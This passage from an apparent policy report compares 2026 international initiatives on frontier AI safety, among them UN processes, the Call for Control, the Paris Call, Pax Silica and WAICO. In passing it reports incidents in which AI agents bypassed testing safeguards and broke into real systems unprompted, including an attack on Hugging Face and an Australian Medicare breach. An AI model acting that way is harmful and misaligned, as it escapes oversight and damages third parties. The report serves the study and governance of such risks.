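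The first annex was a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. The panel and national regulators would help develop a common way to test the most capable models, with shared risk categories. The framework would also set a minimum level of transparency and thresholds for disclosure. A government without a testing institute could then compare results from several countries instead of relying on one developer's account. The annex would go further than the Network's agreed methods, which set no thresholds.

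The proposal does not appear to have advanced so far. The first Dialogue could not have adopted it, because the format does not allow negotiated agreements. Neither Chatham House nor Tanner and colleagues mention it in their accounts of the meeting. The common understandings due in 2027 could still include parts of it.

Guterres has since called for something similar. At an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that his speech also covered comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. But dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks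 On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as asking states at the close only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

### Whether a seat for every state is worth having

Camelli and de Mooij admit that the G7 and the OECD can write technical standards faster than the UN, but argue that only the UN can give rules legitimacy, because every state belongs to it. They cite a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries took part in none of the international AI governance initiatives it sampled. The New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries signed in February 2026, has probably reduced the number of countries left out, but most signatories had little part in writing it. At the UN, a country such as Nigeria can put its case without needing an invitation.

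A seat does not guarantee influence, however. At a Global Network Initiative event in Geneva, participants complained that multilateral forums do not show how outside contributions affect the results, and that inclusion often remains symbolic. They were speaking mainly about civil society and affected communities, but a small state can have the same problem if, for example, it submits a proposal on incident reporting and never learns why the co-chairs left it out of their summary.

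Capacity-building is a more practical benefit. By November a UN-supported network had 27 centres for AI training and cooperation across five regions. Funding is less certain. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that in July the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said a proposed AI fund would move forward in the session starting in September. Four months later Guterres was still describing a fund as a proposal. Capacity-building overlaps with safety because governments need some of the same skills to check developers' safety claims. Some people may still worry that it draws attention away from severe risks, since governments ranked it above safety.

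Supporters also hope that universal membership will stop states from learning about important decisions only after they are made. The UN sent the panel's preliminary report to all 193 members before the Dialogue, so a small island state received it along with the United States. But the decisions that hurt outsiders most in 2026 were made outside the UN. The US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 less than four weeks before the Geneva meeting, and a forum that meets for two days a year could not have warned them.

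Universal membership would be more useful for reporting incidents, because an agent can break into a server anywhere. A small club might never hear about an attack on a hospital in a country outside it. But the UN has not set up a reporting system, and the Dialogue's lack of staff and money would make it hard to set one up.

Universal membership slowed the UN's negotiation of the rules, in line with the usual objection that the UN is slow, but a small group of experts worked fast once governments had appointed it. Almost 22 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, compared with a little over five for the G7's code of conduct. Governments took eleven of the 22 months to agree on resolution 79/325. The experts completed their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*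 (2026), and published the September brief less than three months later.

The lack of access to models is harder to address. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* notes the panel's finding that safety tools often depend on limited test data from companies. WAM (2026) reported that when the September brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, and urged states to explore a new international institution. Laboratories can decline his invitation, and those that accept can choose what to share. A mandate to receive incident reports in confidence would help more, but the Assembly could not force a company to send them.

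The UN also has no power over developers. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but thinks it can help other countries align their rules. Developers would then face similar requirements in many markets, which would make those requirements harder to ignore and cheaper to meet. Aligned rules could have some effect on products on sale, but they would do little about training runs and internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach began.

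A universal forum does not prevent smaller groups from acting first. Baerbock told governments in Geneva that they did not have to wait for all 193 states to agree, and that coalitions from several regions had helped advance action on climate change and human rights in the same way.

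## The 2026 Call for Control and Paris Call

In autumn 2026, two groups of governments acted on frontier AI without waiting for all 193 UN members. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed. On 9 November, France secured support from six states, ten companies and four civil society groups for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither text is legally binding, and the American and Chinese governments signed neither. Small states such as Norway and Finland had mostly joined groupings that larger powers started, but for the Call for Control they wrote the text and sought supporters themselves.

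### How the Call for Control began

In mid-September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting foreign colleagues about AI. A week earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quoted Støre as arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three military companies had said they were losing control of their products.

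Five days after that interview appeared, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call in New York, where leaders were gathering for the UN General Assembly. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Medicare breach in Australia was a more recent case. The office of Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, had known about it for about two days when his name appeared on the Call, and he made it public two days later.

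### The three demands

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains a separate demand for each of three audiences:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
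3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The leaders demanded that companies test their models but did not promise to pass laws requiring it, and only governments can make testing mandatory. Testing before deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was still training or testing the agents involved.

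The demand on governments offers the most to outside states. Shared incident reports could have warned Australia sooner, and access to trusted evaluation would help a government without a testing institute. The leaders did not say who would pay for this access or which institutes would provide it.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement neither creates a UN agency nor specifies the thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work out such thresholds by early 2025, and the new Call leaves the same task to later negotiations.

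Some descriptions of the plan were stronger than the signed text. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that UN members should "work toward establishing" the institution, but the leaders had only asked them to explore the idea. Both the Anews article and Stubb's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mention independent audits, while the signed text mentions only evaluation. The two initiators may have wanted a stronger text and softened it to win signatures, but this is a guess.

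The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Of the leaders, Støre came closest to asking for this, saying in the Finnish press release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

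### Who signed and who stayed away

The Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which is one reason press reports counted 20, 21 or 22 countries.

| Region | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
| Middle East, counting Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
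| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Americas | Canada | 1 |

More than half of the countries are European, and none is in Latin America or South Asia. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but leaders from only eight of the EU's 27 member states joined her.

The signatories include both democracies and non-democracies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) classes Australia and Canada as democracies, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as non-democracies. Most political scientists would also class Bahrain and Kazakhstan as non-democracies. The wording probably made it easier for both kinds of government to sign, since the leaders referred to international law but not to human rights or democracy. The Council of Europe, by contrast, opened the negotiations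 on its AI convention only to states that shared its values. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and a president or head of government signed for every other country.

Chatham House describes all the signatories as "arguably" middle powers. The term fits Germany or Canada better than Moldova, which has a small market and little AI industry. Moldova can add a vote at the UN but has few ways to pressure a developer.

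Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the Call. Italy, Poland, South Korea and Brazil were also absent. Of the ten members of the Network of testing institutes, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore were represented. Without Britain, the Call lacked the outside state whose institute has the best-documented access to unreleased models.

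Few of the absent governments explained their absence. Britain and France may have preferred their own initiatives. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. France held its own meeting seven weeks later.

The two initiators kept the choice of forum open. In DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relayed interviews with Politico, Stubb said he preferred a body within the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not want people to reject the idea just because the UN would run it. He also thought safeguards were in the interest of both Washington and Beijing, whose leaders were about to meet.

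Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject, because they were more focused than the UN. A smaller forum might decide faster, but it would leave out most of the governments that had asked for action. Of the 20 countries, only Canada and Germany belong to the G7, and only those two, Australia, South Africa and Türkiye belong to the G20. Norway belongs to neither, and Finland takes part only through the EU.

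### The October meeting

The initiators held an online follow-up on 28 October. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part, by the Norwegian government's count. That is eleven more countries than at the launch, but governments could attend without signing, and it is unclear how many of the newcomers have endorsed the text. Romania, which was not on the original list, sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu.

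Støre and Stubb issued a joint statement afterwards. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* quotes Støre as saying that the participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested states will study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania offered to contribute its experience, particularly in thematic groups. Leaving the work to interested states resembles the Network's opt-in approach and means one reluctant government among the 31 need not delay the others.

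Romania's foreign ministry also wanted action against disinformation and the misuse of AI in military applications, neither of which the September text mentions. The UN's scientific panel may not deal with military AI at all, so an informal coalition could be a useful place to discuss it. But the subject could also distract a group that has yet to define a threshold or agree on a format for incident reports. New participants can slow a coalition by adding subjects, even if they don't object to the original ones.

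### The meeting behind the Paris Call

The Paris Call came out of a video meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held with about fifty participants. It followed up a session with AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world needed an "international forum", according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

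Many participants did not sign. The table combines the French presidency's list of attendees, as reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, with the signatories named by the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

| State | Part in the meeting | Signed the Paris Call | Endorsed the Call for Control at its launch |
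|---|---|---|---|
| France | Host | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Leader | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | Leader | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Leader | No | No |
| United States | Treasury secretary | No | No |

France was thus the only one of the six states that had not already endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish text. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This may explain why Japan is not on the Canadian list.

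Representatives of the UN and the OECD attended, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan found no official EU representative on the list. That is surprising because the EU has the strictest law on testing frontier models and von der Leyen had signed the earlier Call.

The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Eight of them are based in states that did not sign: four in the United States and one each in Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan. Governments outside the United States therefore obtained promises from leading American developers without the US government signing. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not join, and no Chinese developer signed.

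Four civil society groups completed the list: LawZero, a safety research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

### What the Paris signatories promised

Governments, developers and researchers promised to set up a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models. According to ABC Color's account of the French communiqué, they want to look most closely at cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

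The repository could be more useful to outside states than the Network's joint tests, whose reports do not identify which model did better. Global News expects the standard format to let people compare models, although developers could withhold results they consider sensitive. Anyone could use the repository, so access gives a government no reason to sign.

The signatories want to build the framework on the Network's work, but few of them are members. Canada and France are, while Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU. Bahrain and Norway are not represented. Britain coordinates the Network and Japan is a member, but neither signed the Paris Call. The Network's members would also have to agree before it took on a larger task.

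The signatories promised to improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan to open secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers could report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the most concrete of the promises because any government can open a channel without waiting for a developer. The reported commitments set no deadline for a company to warn a foreign government, so it is unclear whether they would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

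On responsibility, developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also agreed to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to strengthen internal oversight and to have a way to interrupt a system's operation. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Clearer liability would matter to a country whose hospitals were harmed by a foreign company's AI agent, but it requires new laws or court decisions.

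The French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to combine commitments by AI companies with an international response to the risks of frontier models. This is true only in a narrow sense, because developers from several regions had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The newer part is that states and companies have signed the same text, and each has tasks under it.

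In an interview reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron went further and spoke of creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation. He wanted European rules and planned to press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. The same article covers a separate charter on protecting children, which AI companies were to support at the Paris Peace Forum.

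### Comparing the two Calls

| Question | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Leaders of other countries | States, companies and civil society groups |
| What do signatories receive? | A part in meetings and expert talks | A part in building the framework; the repository is open to everyone |
| What do governments owe? | Nothing specific, although they call for common standards and shared incident reports | Whistleblower channels, clearer liability rules and better alerts, all voluntary |
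| What do developers owe? | Nothing, since no company signed | Published risks, outside evaluation and a way to interrupt their systems, all voluntary |
| How are decisions taken? | No published rule | No published rule |
| What follow-up is there? | The October meeting and work by experts | The evaluation framework and a study of an incident mechanism, with no announced timetable |

The six Paris states made more detailed promises than the larger September group, and the presence of companies explains this better than the size of the group. Developers can promise to open their models to outsiders, which governments without any developers can only ask for. Five of the six Paris states had also signed the September text, and nothing suggests that Kenya or South Africa had stopped them from going further.

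That gain came with a narrower group of states. Fifteen of the countries that backed the Call for Control did not sign in Paris, including Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. None of their leaders is on the French list of participants, and it is unclear whether France invited them. Sierra Leone's president was the only African leader in Paris. In effect, six governments and ten companies began designing an evaluation framework that African countries may later have to rely on.

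The two groups could easily combine their work. The September signatories have asked for shared incident reports, and the companies in Paris have promised better alerts. Norway, Finland, Canada, Bahrain and the Netherlands belong to both groups. If they connected the two, the other fifteen countries could receive the alerts without joining another forum.

### Britain's plans for the G20

In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September, Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global AI agreement. He joined Macron's meeting by video on 9 November, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and repeated that AI would be prominent in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. According to Libnanews, Downing Street's account of the meeting linked cooperation on risks to AI's potential benefits, such as treatments for cancer and dementia.

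The G20 would solve one problem that both Calls have, because the United States and China are members. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union also belong, so it would be more representative of the world's population than the Paris group. But the G20 works by consensus, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. Britain might end up with a text as mild as the New Delhi declaration, which both developer states signed. Britain's emphasis on medical benefits could help keep reluctant governments in the talks, but it could also draw attention away from severe risks, as investment did at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

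Britain may contribute more through its own law. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that the government would consider making it mandatory to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. Such a law could apply to Google DeepMind's London office, even though Google did not sign the Paris Call. Chatham House wants Britain to help lead coordination among the middle powers on AI, and a working system for incident reports would give Britain something useful to share with them.

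### Whether to enforce existing law first

The Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch objected to the Call for Control on its first day. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to prevent harm but said politicians had misunderstood the problem. He argued that they were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. According to cash.ch, he said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. The EU and the American government could instead act immediately by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for chief executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

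The objection applies most strongly to von der Leyen, because the Commission is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. If it does not use the powers it has, developers have little reason to fear new ones. The objection applies less to most other signatories. Kenya and Moldova, for example, have no comparable law on frontier models, and their markets are too small to give them leverage over American companies. Spielkamp's remedy also depends partly on Washington, which outside states have the least power to influence.

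Computer crime laws may be less suitable than he suggests. They usually require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that executives intended a break-in that an agent carried out unprompted. Liability rules avoid this difficulty, but European leaders are still debating them. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said on 13 November that the leaders had discussed who should answer for an accident caused by a chain of AI systems without human control at each step. Adevărul's *Nicușor Dan cere reglementări pentru inteligența artificială* reports that they took no decisions and will return to AI in February. Dan worried that safety rules might hold Europe back in economic competition, so enforcing the law at home also runs into the disputes that slow diplomacy.

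Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism of the Paris Call. He told Global News he had nothing against its contents, but voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow them up. Evidence from the reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct supports his view. Most of the organisations that pledged to use the scheme's new version, including the Paris signatory Mistral AI, had not done so by the end of November.

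Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate new agreements, so neither critic has shown that the Calls do harm. The Calls would do harm if governments used signing them as an excuse not to enforce their own laws.

### Starting without the United States and China

One argument for starting without the developer states is speed. Stubb and Støre published a text with 20 countries behind it within days of Støre's September interview, and neither Washington nor Beijing could delay it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, treated the Call as a beginning and said that governments had to keep finding practical ways to involve more countries. In the meantime, outside states can also agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to report it. The two developer states could then join a working system later instead of having to negotiate a new one.

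A coalition of outsiders may also have more influence over companies than a single small government does. The September signatories include the European Commission and several large markets where developers want to sell. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it, according to Chatham House. His idea fits poorly with the September signatories, which include several undemocratic governments. A coalition to build models would probably have to be smaller than one to exchange warnings.

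The weakness is that outside states cannot inspect a training run in California or Beijing. BetaKit questions how effective the Paris commitments can be without the two countries that lead in AI. Company signatures only partly fill the gap, because a US order like the one against Claude Fable 5 in June could stop Anthropic or OpenAI from giving foreign evaluators the access they promised in Paris.

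## Groupings led by Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Calls of autumn 2026, but each leads its own grouping. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, and its members sign non-binding declarations. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty in July 2026, mainly to help developing countries use AI. Both groupings can offer outside states investment, training and regular contact with a government that has power over developers, but neither has yet done much about the dangers of frontier models.

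### The founding declaration of Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025). The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound used to make silicon for chips. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD sent guests, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reported. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, took part but did not sign.

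The founders agreed to cooperate on every layer of the technology, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They planned to seek joint investments and to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "countries of concern". They did not name those countries, but Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing dependence on China.

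New members of Pax Silica sign the text that the founders wrote. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, and India joined on 20 February, during its AI summit. Ten more signed around the time of a second Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 after that summit. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than twelve "affiliate" countries took part without joining. The State Department coordinates the initiative and appears not to have published any admission rules.

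In March, EU member states refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, was touring Europe at the time and called laws such as the EU's AI Act "innovation killers". The member states gave preliminary consent in early June, and the Commission signed for the whole EU later that month.

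### What partners have gained

On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, paid for from an existing chip security fund. It wants a digital system that certifies where shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that they clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other Pax Silica economies may follow. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund, which equals about three hours of the spending that the five largest American technology companies expect this year. It questions how the United States will finance and monitor the fund.

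The Dutch government wanted influence as well as trade. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to lobby against the Match Act, an American bill, when he announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains that the bill would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of certain machines in China. Membership gives the Dutch another place to argue their case, but it does not give them a vote on American export controls.

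For the Emirates, a columnist in the newspaper Al Bayan points to a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement with Washington on critical minerals. It is hard to tell how much Pax Silica contributed to either. An Emirati state fund put $600 million into a minerals venture with an American government agency in October 2025, before the initiative existed.

Membership in Pax Silica has not secured access to models. The founders had listed frontier models as an area for cooperation, but the American order against Claude Fable 5 made no exception for members and was still in force when the June summit opened.

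### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), names two things that the signatories should protect:

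- *Sensitive technologies* are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They count as sensitive if a hostile actor could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from them, or undue economic leverage. They also count if their misuse or unauthorised transfer could pose significant risks to security.
- *Critical infrastructure* means the ports, transport, energy, communications and digital systems on which AI supply chains rely, if their disruption, hostile control or a leak of their data would cause significant harm.

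The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies. They do not promise to pass a law, pay into a fund or ban a particular supplier, and they face no penalty for doing nothing. Five proposed working groups would do the practical work, on "pro-innovation" policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. Participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The declaration does not set out how the groups will make decisions.

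The definitions are broad enough to cover almost any part of the industry. The Al Bayan columnist expects the partners to negotiate next over which technologies to protect and on what terms equipment, knowledge and capital may cross borders. Those talks will matter more than the declaration, because a list of protected technologies could affect what a company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi may sell to China.

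The text also uses "super intelligence" throughout, which is Washington's name for AI in general. Researchers usually use the term for a system far more capable than people. According to a footnote, some participants take it to mean "artificial intelligence", so the working group on "SI security and resilience" is not necessarily about controlling superhuman systems.

### The expected European signatures

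Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg nevertheless expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

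There is no sign that they did. Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December, but this is weak evidence because the site may have repeated the November list. The delay may not be a refusal, since three of the four had signed the founding declaration and Sweden had joined before the EU did.

The German, Dutch and Swedish leaders signed a different text at the Élysée Palace around the start of December. With three other European leaders and eight companies, they promised to speed up AI development in Europe. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying there that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology in the past year. Europeans can pursue this plan and still work with Washington on supply chains, but her remark suggests that the Commission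 does not think membership of Pax Silica guarantees supply.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered training, joint research and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries, including China but no G7 or EU members, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

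According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, take a "people-centered approach" and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not cover voting, contributions or the admission of new members, so it is unclear whether a small member could block a Chinese proposal or be outvoted on its own.

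China has welcomed latecomers. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total has since reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. In October, China also invited the European Commission, as Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reported. Shortly before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join.

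The benefits for developing countries are still mostly planned. WAICO is supposed to help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and teaching projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. A country that cannot afford its own training centres could gain a good deal. In July, a Chinese government agency announced a separate plan for AI cooperation, covering areas from computing to "security governance", but it is unclear how much of it WAICO will take on.

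WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's requests there included affordable access to models and computing power for all countries. The organisation's legal status is less clear. Russia's government accepted the agreement that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records. Klerk.ru gives the agreement's effective date as 26 November, but that is also the date of the Russian decree accepting it. WAICO may therefore have begun meeting before its treaty was in force for all signatories.

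### How little either grouping does about frontier safety

Pax Silica addresses the theft of models, one of the dangers of frontier AI. Somebody who stole a model could remove its safeguards and use it to plan attacks. The San Francisco Declaration covers both stolen software and misuse. At the November meeting, Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, discussed model security with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. But the signatories did not mention testing models, limiting their capabilities or reporting incidents.

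The declaration does not cover incidents like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's agent, and no hostile state was using it. The portal also falls outside the declaration's definition of critical infrastructure, because a server that publishes health statistics is not part of an AI supply chain. Australia signed the declaration less than two months after making the breach public, but gained no right to earlier warning of a similar breach.

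The United States handles testing outside Pax Silica, under an executive order of 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Neither Pax Silica text gives partners a role in this. Partners may even face pressure against strict regulation. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could still require safety tests, but it could expect the United States to object.

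RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but the members have not announced a testing programme, a danger threshold or a channel for warnings. At the Beijing summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for action against military uses. These subjects matter to many members, but addressing them would not show whether a new Chinese model is dangerous.

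China has some of the expertise that WAICO would need. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating large models. If WAICO joined the initiative, countries such as Laos could learn to test the models they use. Beijing could also require Chinese developers to cooperate. For now, the United States and China have chosen to discuss warnings about serious incidents directly with each other.

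### What each government says about the groupings

The State Department calls Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others". Helberg told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He also wants an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact because he thinks its emphasis on "digital sovereignty" encourages states to waste money duplicating technology. He is targeting dependence on Chinese suppliers more than WAICO itself. When India joined, he said the members were rejecting "weaponised dependency".

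China presents WAICO as a response to developing countries that want to share in the benefits of AI. President Xi Jinping called it a milestone at a conference, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned there against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a rebuke of American policy. After the San Francisco signing, VOA (2026) paraphrased the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as saying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

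Both complaints have some basis. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, so it could hurt chipmakers by cutting supplies. But the order against Claude Fable 5 showed that customers can depend on the United States in much the same way. Pax Silica is less closed than Mao suggests, since it had 26 signatories by late November, including Argentina and Kazakhstan. China's grouping is open to its rivals, at least in principle, but Beijing risks little by inviting governments that will probably decline.

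### States in more than one grouping

At least seven of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, as well as the European Commission, have also signed a text led by Washington or Beijing. In the table, a dash means no signature has been reported.

| Signatory of the Call for Control | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 2025 | November 2026 | – |
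| Singapore | December 2025 | November 2026 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2026 | November 2026 | – |
| Germany | June 2026 | – | – |
| Netherlands | June 2026 | – | – |
| European Commission | June 2026 | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | – | July 2026 |
| South Africa | – | – | July 2026 |

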